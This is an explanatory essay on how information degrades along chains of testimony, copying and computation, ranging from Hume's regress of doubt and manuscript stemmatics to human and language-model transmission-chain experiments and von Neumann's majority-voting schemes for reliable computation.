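Lewis and Russell made their mistake about probability in general. In 1929 Lewis argued that if every probable claim rested on another merely probable claim, without end, the probability of the first would be zero, so something must be certain. Russell published a similar argument in 1948. The next year the philosopher Hans Reichenbach pointed out the missing term in a letter to Russell, who conceded the error within about three weeks. Lewis did not concede. He doubted that anyone could prove that such a series would settle at a value other than zero, and Reichenbach died in 1953 without offering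 a proof. Atkinson and Peijnenburg give examples that settle at nonzero values, and show that a steady series always does so unless its links take extreme values.

### What a belief owes to its source

One of these examples concerns inheritance in bacteria, but it applies equally to a chain of tellers. A bacterium has a certain trait with probability 99% if its mother had it and 4% if she did not. After many generations, the probability settles at 80%. With ten generations between an ancestor and a bacterium, the probability is 91.4% if the ancestor had the trait and 34.5% if it did not, so the ancestor's trait still makes a large difference. With a hundred generations between them, the figures are 80.1% and 79.6%.

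Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this "fading foundations". They think it favors the view that a belief can have support without a certain starting point, because the support comes from the links taken together. It is less encouraging for chains of testimony. Anyone who knows the two rates can work out the 80% without hearing about any ancestor, because it is the share of carriers in a population that has bred at these rates for a long time. Similarly, someone at the end of a long line of tellers may hold a steady and well-founded belief that would have been the same had the first witness seen the opposite. Laplace's tickets are an example, in which the chain settles at the prior.

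Part of the source's influence survives any number of links if the links become close to perfect quickly enough. Suppose α − β is 3/4 at one link, 8/9 at the next, then 15/16, 24/25 and so on. The product of these fractions stays above one half, however many there are. Atkinson and Peijnenburg work through a chain of this kind in which the final probability approaches 7/8 if the source is true and 3/8 if it is false.

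Hume's printers could preserve the memory of Caesar for ever only if later editions were so much more accurate than earlier ones that the expected total number of serious corruptions stayed below some fixed limit, no matter how many editions followed. It would not be enough for every edition to be very accurate. But over the few hundred copyings that separate a modern reader from Rome, a low and constant error rate may be good enough.

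### Whether reason requires the next check

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid made a simpler objection to Hume in 1785. If Maurice examines his record and finds he is good at sums, Reid would say this should strengthen his belief in the total. Hume seems to agree in the same chapter, writing that a mathematician's confidence grows each time he rechecks his proofs, and grows further when his friends approve them. Millican thinks this objection exposes a gap in Hume's argument but does not refute it, because Hume's defenders may still find a reason why the later checks must reduce confidence.

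His own objection is that there is no duty to keep checking. He imagines that he has solved a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if his answer is wrong. If he is worried about the answer, he should redo the mathematics, perhaps by another method. Studying his own reliability will not help him find the solution, but it becomes useful if someone offers him insurance, much as in Hooper's arithmetic. If his records show that he gets 95% of such equations right, he should pay up to $50 for the insurance.

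The next check, on how well he estimates his own reliability, is much harder to find a use for. He would need a record of past estimates and an independent way to tell how good they were. If the record showed his estimates were always three points too high, he should lower the 95% to 92% and pay up to $80 for the insurance. He should keep his solution to the equation, because it is still far more likely to be right than any alternative. He would almost certainly have no record for the check after that, on how well he judges his own estimates.

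Defenders of Hume reply that stopping anywhere is arbitrary. In 1989, William Morris called it "sheer dogmatism" to check a judgment and then refuse to check the check, unless someone can show that the first check is infallible. Millican answers that experience gives us a reason to stop. Hume says that reason is "a kind of cause", to be trusted according to its record of success. People reason worse about their own competence in the abstract than about problems they have practiced. A method that destroys every belief, including those that would have been right more than 90% of the time, also has a terrible record. Millican adds that a computer program designed to check its own checks would have to reuse the methods it had already applied, unless it had outside information about their accuracy.

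This seems to be the more damaging of the two modern replies. The rule of total probability shows that endless doubt need not destroy belief, but Maurice can apply it only if he has values for α and β at every level. Beyond the second or third level he has no evidence for these values, and inventing them would not help him judge his sum. Millican also doubts that Atkinson and Peijnenburg have rescued what Hume meant, since a mere decline in the effect of successive doubts would hardly justify the importance Hume gave the argument. He conjectures that Hume came to see the flaw himself, which would explain why the argument does not appear in the *Enquiry* of 1748.

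### Does knowledge pass along undiminished?

Philosophers writing about testimony in the late twentieth century mostly asked whether a hearer can know something on a speaker's word, and less often how probable it is. Many of them, including Tyler Burge and John Hardwig, are what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls non-reductionists. On this view, hearers may believe what someone tells them unless they have an undefeated reason to think it false or unlikely. They need no prior evidence that the speaker is reliable.

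Burge's 1993 article *Content Preservation* supports this by comparing testimony to memory. Someone working through a long proof relies on memory to keep the earlier lines available, but memory adds nothing to the argument, and the proof contains no premise stating that their memory is good. Burge thinks understanding another person's words can play a similar role, so that a hearer receives a claim without inferring it from premises about the speaker. A claim that passes through ten people then rests on whatever grounds the first one had, and the hearer does not need ten further premises about honesty and hearing.

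This removes one reason to think that knowledge must weaken along a chain, which is that each teller adds an uncertain premise to the hearer's argument. But it does not make the tellers more accurate, just as leaving memory out of a proof's premises does not stop the person doing the proof from misremembering a line.

Hardwig examined how experts depend on other experts. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all of the work or judged every part of it. If knowing a result requires having the evidence for it, no single author knows the result. Hardwig thought that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or only the group knows. The arrangement is closer to a tree than to a chain, because each physicist contributes a different part and the result may depend on all of them.

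Both pictures suggest that a person or group must know something before others can learn it from them. Jennifer Lackey challenges this with several counterexamples, including the creationist who teaches evolution without believing it. In another, a woman has two faults that cancel out. Whenever she sees a deer she takes it for a horse, and whenever she takes a deer for a horse she lies and says that she saw a deer. Her reports are reliable although her beliefs about the animals are false, so a hearer can apparently learn from her that there is a deer nearby, which she does not know herself. Critics may reply that her hearers are merely lucky, but the case stipulates that her pattern is stable, and people usually want stable reliability from a witness. If Lackey is right, what the teller says must be reliable at each link, whatever the teller believes.

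Lackey does not conclude that hearers may believe anything they come across. The encyclopedia also gives her case of a notebook, apparently in English, dropped by passing aliens. In it they seem to report that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no particular reason to think this false, but also has no idea whether the marks mean what they seem to mean or whether the aliens tell the truth, so believing the notebook looks irrational.

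Whether a link transmits knowledge and how confident the last hearer should be are separate questions, and the answer to either can be favorable when the other is not. Suppose a true report passes through a hundred tellers, each of whom garbles one report in a hundred beyond repair, but nobody garbles this one. On Burge's view, nothing at any link prevents the last hearer from knowing what the first witness knew. But a hearer who knows how many tellers there were, and how often they err, should be only about 37% confident in the report. This hearer has reason to think the report unlikely to be true, and so loses the right to believe it. Another hearer who gets the same report from the same teller, without knowing that the chain is so long, may keep that right.

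The bacteria are the opposite case. Someone who knows the two rates of inheritance can be 80% confident that a bacterium has the trait, and may well be right. Learning from a message whether its ancestor a hundred generations back had the trait would change that figure by less than a percentage point, so the message could account for hardly any of the confidence.

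## What happens to messages passed from person to person and from model to model

Agreement between two chains of testimony is strong evidence only if chains that go wrong tend to arrive at different wrong answers, as Laplace's formula assumes. Records from scribes, storytellers and language models let us test this assumption, and it holds much better for some errors than for others.

### Weighing lines of copies

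Hooper expected several agreeing lines of copies to outlast any one of them, but he did not say what to do when the lines differ. Nineteenth-century editors of ancient texts developed a method for handling such differences. It is usually named after the German scholar Karl Lachmann, whose edition of the Roman poet Lucretius appeared in 1850. The editor first works out which copies descend from which, because a hundred copies of one bad manuscript have no more authority than that manuscript.

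Suppose a lost chronicle read "The king sailed at dawn with nine ships and forty men, and landed on the south shore", and five copies survive.

| Copy | Sailed at | Ships | Men | Landed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dawn | five | forty | south shore |
| B | dawn | nine | fourteen | south shore |
| C | dusk | nine | forty | north shore |
| D | dusk | nine | forty | north shore |
| E | dusk | nine | sixty | north shore |

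In all five copies, the next sentence has the sun rising as the fleet leaves harbour, so "dusk" in C, D and E is a mistake. Three scribes are unlikely to have made it separately, so the editor infers that these copies descend from one lost copy that already contained it. Only shared mistakes are evidence of such a copy. C, D and E also agree on nine ships, but any faithful copy would have the same number.

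That leaves three lines of descent: A, B, and the lost copy behind the other three. C and D have forty men and E does not, so the lost copy probably had forty. The editor then compares the three lines and finds that two have nine ships, two have forty men, and two have the south shore. Taking the majority reading each time restores the original sentence, which no surviving copy preserves whole. If the editor had counted copies instead, the result would have been the text of C, which has the wrong time of day and the wrong shore. The family tree matters most for the shore, because both readings make sense and nothing else in the text shows which is right.

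Building a family tree of manuscripts from their shared mistakes depends on mistakes that two scribes are unlikely to make independently. Two scribes can easily skip from a word to its next occurrence a few lines down and lose the same passage, so a shared gap like this is weak evidence that their manuscripts are related. A copy that combines readings from two manuscripts also doesn't fit the tree, because it belongs to two branches at once.

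A vote also can't remove a mistake that was already in the surviving copies' latest common ancestor. Lachmann traced the copies of Lucretius back to one such manuscript. He worked out that it had 26 lines to a page, partly because some displaced blocks of verse were exactly as long as one of its leaves. Where that manuscript was wrong, he could only conjecture what the original said. In 1928 the French medievalist Joseph Bédier complained that nearly all the trees editors drew had just two main branches, which ties the vote when they disagree and lets the editor choose the reading he prefers.

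### People retelling stories and warnings

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied retelling in two ways for his book *Remembering* (1932). In serial reproduction, a story passed along a line of people, each writing it out for the next. In repeated reproduction, the same person recalled a story repeatedly, after longer and longer delays. His best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale he chose partly because he expected it to change a great deal.

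According to Study Mind's *Bartlett (Memory)*, a revision guide, 20 British participants read the tale twice, then recalled it after 15 minutes and again at intervals of up to almost ten years. Seventeen of them forgot or changed the title. Canoes became boats, and seal hunting became fishing. DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts* reproduces one version recalled after 20 hours, in which a young man declines to join a war party "on the ground of family ties" and someone cries out that the enemy are ghosts. In the original, the ghosts are the war party that the other young man has joined. These changes follow a pattern, making the tale more like a story a British reader would expect.

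Several partial replications of Bartlett's repeated recall experiments failed. Bergman and Roediger then followed his procedure closely in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, testing recall after 15 minutes, one week and six months. Like Bartlett, they found that distortion grew with time.

Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett*, argue that Bartlett's experiments do not show that memory is always unreliable, though textbooks often say they do, and that he reported some strikingly accurate recall himself. On his theory, people transform what does not fit their expectations and keep what does, so a retold story should settle into a stable, conventional form. *The serial reproduction of an urban myth* reports a test of this theory in which people recalled the tale of the vanishing hitchhiker better than "The War of the Ghosts" over five reproductions. A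 chain can therefore look very faithful because the message already had the form it would have drifted toward.

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) measured details and slant separately. They ran 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read media articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, a disputed antibacterial agent, then discussed them with the second, who talked to the third, and so on. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the second person and three reached the last, all of them distorted. People in the chain added seven new pieces, two of which reached the end.

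Details were lost much as the early calculations assume. After heavy losses at the first two positions, each piece of information had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each handover, and this chance did not differ significantly between kinds of information. At that rate, a piece has about a 21% chance of surviving seven more handovers. The chains also became less alike. On average, 53% of one chain's content at the first position was missing from another chain at the same position, and by the tenth position this had risen to 87%.

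The slant of the message changed more predictably, becoming more alarming because negative statements survived better than positive ones. Speakers also tilted the message toward their own opinion of the risk, though the correlation was weak (0.25), and listeners shifted their opinions toward the message they heard (0.55). When Moussaïd and colleagues simulated this process, a neutral message introduced into a worried population soon came to reflect that worry and had no lasting effect on people's opinions. If several real chains from one source agree on a detail, that is still good evidence for the detail, but if they agree only that triclosan is alarming, the agreement may reflect what the tellers already thought.

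### Chains of language models

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, took stories from five earlier studies of people and asked a January 2023 version of ChatGPT to shorten them, then to shorten its own summaries. Each story went through five chains of three steps, and most of the change happened at the first step. Like people, the model favoured content that was negative, social, threatening or consistent with gender stereotypes. It kept threat-related statements at a rate about 52 percentage points higher than other statements, while the advantage for stereotype-consistent content was only about 6 points. When an event was ambiguous, such as a man taking an old woman's bag either to help her or to steal it, the summaries mostly presented it as negative.

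*Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* reports that people invent more than ChatGPT when they retell a story, which may help explain why Moussaïd's chains diverged from one another.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps, using six models, 20 starting texts and instructions to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They measured each text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, and fitted a line predicting the final value from the initial one:

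final = I + s × initial.

If s is between −1 and 1, applying the line repeatedly moves every text's value toward I/(1 − s), which they call an attractor. The starting value matters less each time, as with Maurice's confidence in his sum. For example, if difficulty is measured in years of schooling, with I = 8 and s = 0.2, texts that start at 5 and 20 years are at 9 and 12 after the first 50 steps, and both approach 10.

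Every combination tested had an attractor. Attractors were strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity fell quickly to almost nothing. Attractors also differed between models, with texts growing shorter in chains of GPT-3.5 and longer in chains of GPT-4o-mini.

Repeated translation by language models can severely distort facts. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models with seven to nine billion parameters translate English documents into other languages and back 100 times. With Thai as the other language, a news item about a lorry driver fined for dropping slabs on a car became a story about a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation after an explosion. Translating through French caused far less distortion. When two models shared the work and each round passed through four languages, the original supported only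 about 5% of the statements in the text by the tenth round, and 4% by the hundredth. Stricter instructions and removing nearly all randomness from the model's choice of words both reduced the distortion. With French and almost no randomness, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady.

Those models were small, but newer ones drift too. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, asked Gemini 3.0 Flash to pass on the important parts of a 195-word news article, and ran 100 chains of 100 steps. Of 26 facts and qualifications, 8.8 survived on average, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived. Hedges typically vanished after about one step, though the claims they had qualified often remained. People who read texts from the ends of such chains found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered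 fewer facts.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a passage on artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain, and sent each through 100 chains. The tentative versions became more confident and the certain ones less so. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 and ended close to 4.4, and their range shrank by 87.5%.

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found a more one-sided drift toward certainty. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% sounded more certain than the original after one rewrite and 40% after five. The share that sounded less certain stayed roughly flat. The two results may be compatible, since radiologists hedge heavily and their sentences could start below the level of certainty the model drifts toward. But that can't fully explain the difference, because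 Haiku also made about a fifth of scientific findings sound more certain when they were already stated confidently. Larger models were not consistently better on the medical sentences.

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) notes that most studies of model chains use translation or social content instead of task facts that a program can check. These studies are better evidence of the direction in which messages drift than of how often a chain of agents working on a task would lose a fact it needed.

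### When parallel chains drift the same way

A small change to Laplace's model shows what such drift does to agreement. Suppose each teller repeats a report faithfully nine times in ten and otherwise replaces it with the version everyone expects, which then never changes. After n tellers, a chain still carries an unexpected report with probability r = 0.9ⁿ. If the expected version is true, every chain ends on it. If it is false, each chain ends on it anyway with probability 1 − r. When the expected version is as likely as not beforehand, k agreeing chains therefore make its probability

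1 / (1 + (1 − r)ᵏ).

The table compares this with Laplace's assumption that errors scatter evenly, here over a hundred possible versions.

| Tellers in each chain | Two agree, errors scatter | Two agree, errors drift | Ten agree, errors drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.97% | 70% | 99% |
| 20 | 99.5% | 56% | 79% |
| 40 | 86% | 51% | 54% |

The tellers in different chains never consult one another here, but their agreement is still weak evidence because they share an expectation. If ten chains had 40 tellers each, all ten would end on the expected version 86% of the time even if it were false.

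A drift weaker than one report in ten can also build up along a chain. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes experiments in which each person learned an artificial language from the previous person's output. It reports that unpredictable variation gradually disappeared, although each learner had only a weak bias against it.

By contrast, a single chain that ends on an unexpected version is very strong evidence in this model, because nobody in it changes a message toward an unexpected version. Editors of manuscripts use a similar rule. Scribes tend to replace a strange word with a familiar one, so editors often prefer the harder reading, sometimes even when most lines of descent have the easier one. This rule can fail because a slip of the pen can also produce a strange word.

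Weak traces of the original message can also be useful to someone who knows the direction of drift. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment, the more assertive half of the sweetener texts finished 0.25 points above the more tentative half, while individual chains varied by about 0.56 points. One chain is therefore very weak evidence of how confident its source was. The average of a hundred chains from the same source would vary by only about 0.06 points, so someone who knew where tentative and assertive texts end up could probably tell which kind the source was. Someone who took the messages at face value would conclude that the source was moderately confident in either case.

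Removing randomness does not solve this problem. Belem and colleagues found that models distorted certainty more often, mostly upward, when they always chose the most likely next word. Parallel copies of one model given the same text would also produce the same output, so they would amount to a single chain. Telling models to preserve certainty worked better. Combined with two other instructions, it made upward and downward shifts about equally common, although around 40% of rewrites still changed the certainty of the original. Comparing copies could remove some of these errors if the copies err in different directions on the same sentence, but the balance across many sentences does not show that they do.

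## Reliable computation from unreliable parts, from von Neumann onward

Prevost and Lhuilier's composite witnesses kept a report reliable by comparing versions along the way, but this worked only when the versions agreed, and it required four times as many people at every stage. The mathematician John von Neumann studied the same problem in machines. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), he asked how a long computation could come out right if every component sometimes fails, including those that check the others. He presented the work in five lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952 and published it in 1956.

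Von Neumann's components take on-or-off signals as input and produce one on-or-off signal. Each time a component acts, it produces the wrong signal with probability ε, regardless of what the rest of the machine is doing. His simplest example is a memory made of one component that feeds its output back into itself. After s cycles it still holds the right value with probability ½(1 + (1 − 2ε)ˢ), the same formula as for a yes-or-no report after s tellers. Von Neumann thought irrelevant results were a greater danger than false ones. After enough cycles, the memory is right about half the time, and its output has almost nothing to do with the value stored in it.

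### Why a single vote at the end fails

A machine can run the whole computation several times and take a majority vote, but the result can't be more reliable than the machine's last component. In *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, the information theorist Claude Shannon (1958) calls this a "Who will watch the watchman" situation, because unreliable components would have to count the votes, so the machine would need votes on the votes, and so on.

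If ε is 1%, the final vote's own 1% error may be acceptable. A worse problem, which even a perfect vote would not remove, is that errors accumulate in each copy throughout the computation. With ε = 1%, a chain of 100 steps is wrong 43.4% of the time, and a perfect vote among three such chains is wrong 40.1% of the time. Reducing the error to 16% takes about 57 chains. After 1,000 steps, each chain's chance of being right exceeds one half by less than one in a billion, and the vote would need about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ chains to reach the same 16%. The number of chains needed grows exponentially with the number of steps n, roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)²ⁿ.

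Running two computers side by side and comparing them occasionally does not help much if the intervals are long. Gács (2008) notes in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* that both will very probably suffer faults between comparisons. He concludes that every part of the machine needs its own means of correction.

### A vote at every step

Von Neumann put the votes inside the computation. His voting component has three inputs and produces whichever value at least two of them carry. Suppose all three should carry the same value, each is wrong with probability a, and their errors are independent. Exactly two are wrong with probability 3a²(1 − a), and all three with probability a³, so the wrong value has a majority with probability

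3a² − 2a³.

Call this m. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the voter works, which has probability (1 − ε)m, or if the majority is right and the voter fails, which has probability ε(1 − m). Together these give

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3a² − 2a³).

The ε at the front is the voter's own error. The rest is what remains of the earlier errors, which for small a is about 3a², much smaller than a. With ε = 1% and a = 5%, the earlier errors contribute about 0.7% and the voter adds 1%, so the output is wrong 1.7% of the time. If three independent outputs of this kind go into another vote, the error falls to 1.09%. A third vote lowers it to 1.03%, and further votes barely change it. The table compares this with a chain of equally reliable components without voting.

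| Steps | Error with a vote at each step | Error without votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 1.71% | 5.9% |
| 2 | 1.09% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 1.03% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 1.03% | 13.2% |
| 100 | 1.03% | 44.0% |

These votes are restoring steps, which compute nothing new and only bring copies of a result back toward agreement. A computing step is more vulnerable to error because its inputs carry different information, so one wrong input may spoil the output. With three inputs, its error can be as high as ε + 3a. A machine therefore has to alternate computing steps with restoring steps, and each restoring step has to correct the errors added by the computing step before it. Von Neumann proved that this alternation can carry out any computation if ε is below 0.73%. To keep the final error at 2%, his construction needs components that fail no more than 0.41% of the time.

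Three inputs have independent errors only if they come from three separate copies of all the earlier steps, and each of those copies needs three copies of the steps before it. The number of components therefore roughly triples with every step. A computation 160 steps long would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components, which von Neumann compared with the supposed number of electrons in the universe.

### The threshold of one sixth

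Even with no work to do, votes only help if the voters are good enough. To find out how good, look for an error rate that a vote leaves unchanged, by setting a equal to ε + (1 − 2ε)(3a² − 2a³). One solution is always a = ½. Dividing it out leaves

(1 − 2ε)a² − (1 − 2ε)a + ε = 0,

and the solutions of this equation are

a = ½(1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))).

If ε is less than 1/6, the smaller solution lies below one half, and repeated votes move any starting error below one half toward that solution. At ε = 1/6 the two solutions merge at one half, and above 1/6 they are no longer real numbers. Each vote then raises any error below one half, bringing it closer to one half.

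Reports that are barely better than a coin toss give the same number. A perfect majority vote among three such reports multiplies their small advantage over a coin by 3/2, and the voter's own noise multiplies it by 1 − 2ε. The advantage grows only if 3/2 × (1 − 2ε) is more than 1, which means ε must be less than 1/6.

The error rate remains high when ε is just under the threshold. It settles at 5.9% if ε is 5%, at 14.6% if ε is 10%, and at 31% if ε is 15%. The threshold of 1/6 is, by coincidence, very close to Prevost and Lhuilier's limit for their composite witnesses, an error rate of about 17% in a different arrangement.

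### Bundles of wires

Von Neumann avoided the tripling with a construction he called multiplexing. It replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires that should all carry the same signal. The designer chooses a margin, Δ. A bundle means "yes" if at least a fraction 1 − Δ of its wires are on and "no" if at most a fraction Δ are on. Anything in between counts as a malfunction.

In a working step, N components operate side by side, and each takes one wire from every input bundle. Errors accumulate here as before. In one of von Neumann's examples, the bundles have five wires and the components take majorities. Two input bundles have four wires on and the third has none, so the output should be "yes". But if the wires that are off in the first two bundles lead to different components, only three of the five output wires come on, and the output is 60% right even though those two bundles were each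 80% right.

A restoring step follows. Each wire splits into three branches, a fixed but haphazard permutation shuffles all the branches, and N voters each take three of them. If a fraction α of the wires was wrong, about 3α² − 2α³ will be wrong afterwards, apart from the voters' own errors. For example, an error of 21.2% falls to 11.6%. Von Neumann compared restoring steps to amplification in electrical circuits, where some vacuum tubes perform the circuit's function and others restore the signal's strength.

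The shuffle is essential because the three branches of one wire always carry the same value. If they all went to one voter, a wrong value would win by three votes to none. The shuffle sends them to different voters, so each voter compares wires with different histories. Without the shuffle, a wrong signal in a machine with feedback could return repeatedly to the component that produced it.

Von Neumann did the full calculation for machines built from what are now called NAND gates, which have two inputs and are off only when both inputs are on. A NAND gate reverses the signal it restores, so each restoring step needs two layers of gates. The best margin was 7%. He found that if ε exceeds 0.0107, the chance of a malfunction stays above some fixed level however large the bundles are. For ε = 0.005 he calculated the following figures.

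| Wires in each bundle | Chance that an operation malfunctions |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.26% |
| 5,000 | 4 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1.6 in ten billion |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

An editor who recalculated the table for a 2010 edition got chances of error up to about five times as large. Adding a few wires to each bundle makes up for the difference. Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every five microseconds, needs bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. Bundles of 17,500 wires would make it about 1,600 times more reliable. He also considered a nervous system with 10¹³ parts, each acting ten times a second, that makes one serious error in 10,000 years. It would need bundles of 28,000 wires, only twice as large as the computer's.

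The bundles can stay this small because the chance of malfunction falls exponentially as wires are added, so bundle size only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of operations. With N wires in a bundle, each original component is still replaced by 3N components, or 60,000 for bundles of 20,000 wires. Von Neumann thought this impractical with the technology of 1952, but not unreasonable for nerve cells.

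Later researchers found that NAND gates can tolerate more noise than von Neumann calculated. *NAND Multiplexing*, a case study for PRISM, a program that analyses random systems, gives a threshold of 0.08856 for gates that fail independently. The case study also corrects an earlier analysis that replaced the shuffle with random draws in which the same wire could be picked more than once. The two methods give different reliabilities for bundles of 20 wires, and the difference shrinks as the bundles grow.

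### How much noise any design can survive

The limit of 1/6 comes from one way of taking votes, and a cleverer design might do better. In 1988, Pippenger gave the first proof that some noise levels below one half prevent reliable computation in every design of a certain kind. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) recounts that his proof covers formulas, which are circuits where each component's output goes to only one other component. If the components have k inputs, no formula can compute reliably when ε is ½ − 1/(2k) or more. Feder extended this result to all circuits, and Evans and Schulman then lowered the limit to ½ − 1/(2√k).

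These proofs work by tracking how many bits of information about an original input survive. A component with noise level ε passes on at most (1 − 2ε)² of the information that reaches it. With 1% noise that is 96%, so a chain of 100 such components preserves at most 1.8% of one bit.

Having several inputs helps because the information can travel by more than one route. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, gives a version of the argument that adds up the information the output carries about each input. A circuit of depth d has at most kᵈ routes of full length, and each carries at most (1 − 2ε)²ᵈ bits. The balance between the number of routes and the loss along them therefore depends on

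k(1 − 2ε)².

If this quantity is 1 or less, the total cannot exceed one bit, however deep the circuit is. So if the correct answer depends on a thousand inputs, the output carries at most a thousandth of a bit about at least one of them, and the circuit is hardly more reliable than a coin toss.

A teller who listens to only one predecessor has k = 1. The expression is then below 1 for any noise, so no rule for interpreting and repeating the message can stop the decay. Correction is possible only if each teller has at least two sources.

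Noise also makes computations longer. For functions of many inputs, Sun's version of the bound implies that a reliable circuit of three-input components must be at least about 4% deeper than a noise-free one if ε is 1%, and about 68% deeper if ε is 10%. Real designs may need much more depth.

For formulas, the exact limit is known in many cases. Evans and Schulman credit Hajek and Weller with proving in 1991 that three-input formulas can compute reliably if ε is below 1/6 but not if it is 1/6 or more, whatever the components do. Their paper extends this to any odd number of inputs. The threshold is 23.3% for five inputs, 27.1% for seven and 29.7% for nine. It rises because larger votes increase a small advantage by more, with a vote among five multiplying it by 15/8. Circuits that reuse outputs might tolerate more noise than formulas. For three inputs, these results put their limit between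 16.7% and 21.1%.

### When the correcting machinery can fail too

Von Neumann allowed for failures in his voters but not in the wiring between them. The computer scientist Peter Gács thought this left out much of the problem. In *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, Gács (1986) observes that the intricate connections multiplexing needs won't fit into three-dimensional space with wires of constant length, and that a longer wire is more likely to fail.

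Gács worked instead with cellular automata, which are arrays of identical simple cells. Each cell updates its state based only on its own state and those of its near neighbours. There are no long wires or special components, so any plan for correcting errors has to exist as a pattern in the cells' states, where errors can damage it too.

A neighbourhood vote is not enough when the cells form a line. Suppose every cell should hold 0, but noise turns two adjacent cells into 1s. If each cell takes the majority of itself and its two neighbours, both 1s survive because each has the other as a neighbour. More of these islands of 1s appear over time until the original content is lost. Toom found a rule that works in two dimensions, in which each cell takes the majority of itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. The cell at an island's north-eastern corner then has two correct neighbours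 and switches back, so the island shrinks from that corner until it disappears.

In a one-dimensional line of cells, a cell at the edge of a run of errors has too little local information to determine which side is wrong. Mathematicians conjectured that no noisy line of cells could store even one bit indefinitely. Gács refuted this by grouping the cells into blocks, each of which simulates a single, more reliable cell. The simulated cells form blocks that simulate still more reliable cells, and so on. Damage to a simulated cell requires at least two separate faults close together, so if damage has probability ε at one level, it has a probability of about ε² at the next and ε⁴ at the one after.

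Faults can also damage the hierarchy itself, for instance by corrupting a cell's record of its position in its block. Gács's cells therefore keep checking whether their surroundings form a proper block, destroy structures that do not fit, and rebuild them from their neighbours. In this later construction, the cells need not all update at once, and a hierarchy for storing a single bit can form from a line of cells that all start in the same state. Gács was surprised that storing one bit on a line seemed to need all the organization required for reliable computation in general.

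His model still assumes that the rule by which each cell updates never fails, so a fault can change only the cell's state. This is a much weaker assumption than a perfect wiring diagram, because every cell uses the same rule. But the rule has to handle all the checking and rebuilding, so the construction depends on every cell having a correct copy of a complicated program.

### Tellers who consult one another

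The closest formal model of testimony chains that consult one another comes from research on broadcasting through noisy networks. In the model from *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy, 2018), one source holds a yes or a no, and successive layers of a network, which can stand for generations of tellers, pass it on. Each teller hears from a few randomly chosen members of the previous generation, and each message has probability ε of being reversed. The teller combines the messages by a fixed rule, this time without error. The question is whether someone who hears from everyone in a very late generation can still guess the original answer better than chance, by a margin that does not shrink to zero as the generations increase.

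If each teller listens to only one person, the network must keep growing for the answer to survive. The average number of listeners per teller, multiplied by (1 − 2ε)², must be more than 1. With 1% noise (ε = 0.01), each generation must be at least 4.1% larger than the one before. After a thousand generations, that growth rate leads to about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ people, the same as the number of separate chains needed for a single vote after a thousand steps.

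Makur and colleagues proved that the answer survives if each person instead listens to three people and believes the majority, provided ε is below 1/6. The size of a generation need only grow with the logarithm of its number in the sequence. In large generations with 5% noise, the proportion of tellers who are wrong settles at about 1%. Most of a generation could still go wrong together by bad luck, but the chance of this falls exponentially with the generation's size. If the logarithmic growth is fast enough, the sum of these chances over all later generations stays small. Prevost and Lhuilier's scheme grew much faster because no two of their composite witnesses shared a source, whereas here many tellers can use the same sources.

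An answer can also survive when each teller has only two sources, although two conflicting messages have no majority. Tellers in one generation say yes only if both messages are yes, and tellers in the next say yes if either message is. This works if ε is below (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.9%, the same threshold as for NAND gates. If each teller has enough sources, generations that grow this slowly can preserve an answer at any noise level below one half.

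Whom each teller consults also matters. In *Broadcasting on Two-Dimensional Regular Grids*, Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2020) arranged tellers in rows, with each row one person longer than the last. Everyone except the people at the ends of a row listens to the two nearest people in the row before. The answer is lost at any noise level if every teller says yes only when both messages say yes, or if every teller says yes only when exactly one does. They conjecture that the same is true of every rule the tellers might share, and that a three-dimensional arrangement could succeed at low noise. *Linear Programs with Polynomial Coefficients and Applications to 1D Cellular Automata* (2022) still lists grids of three or more dimensions as an open question. The difficulty resembles the one on Gács's line. Tellers at the edge of a large patch of error have no local evidence about which side is wrong.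 If villagers compare accounts only with their neighbours, whole districts may come to agree on a false version.

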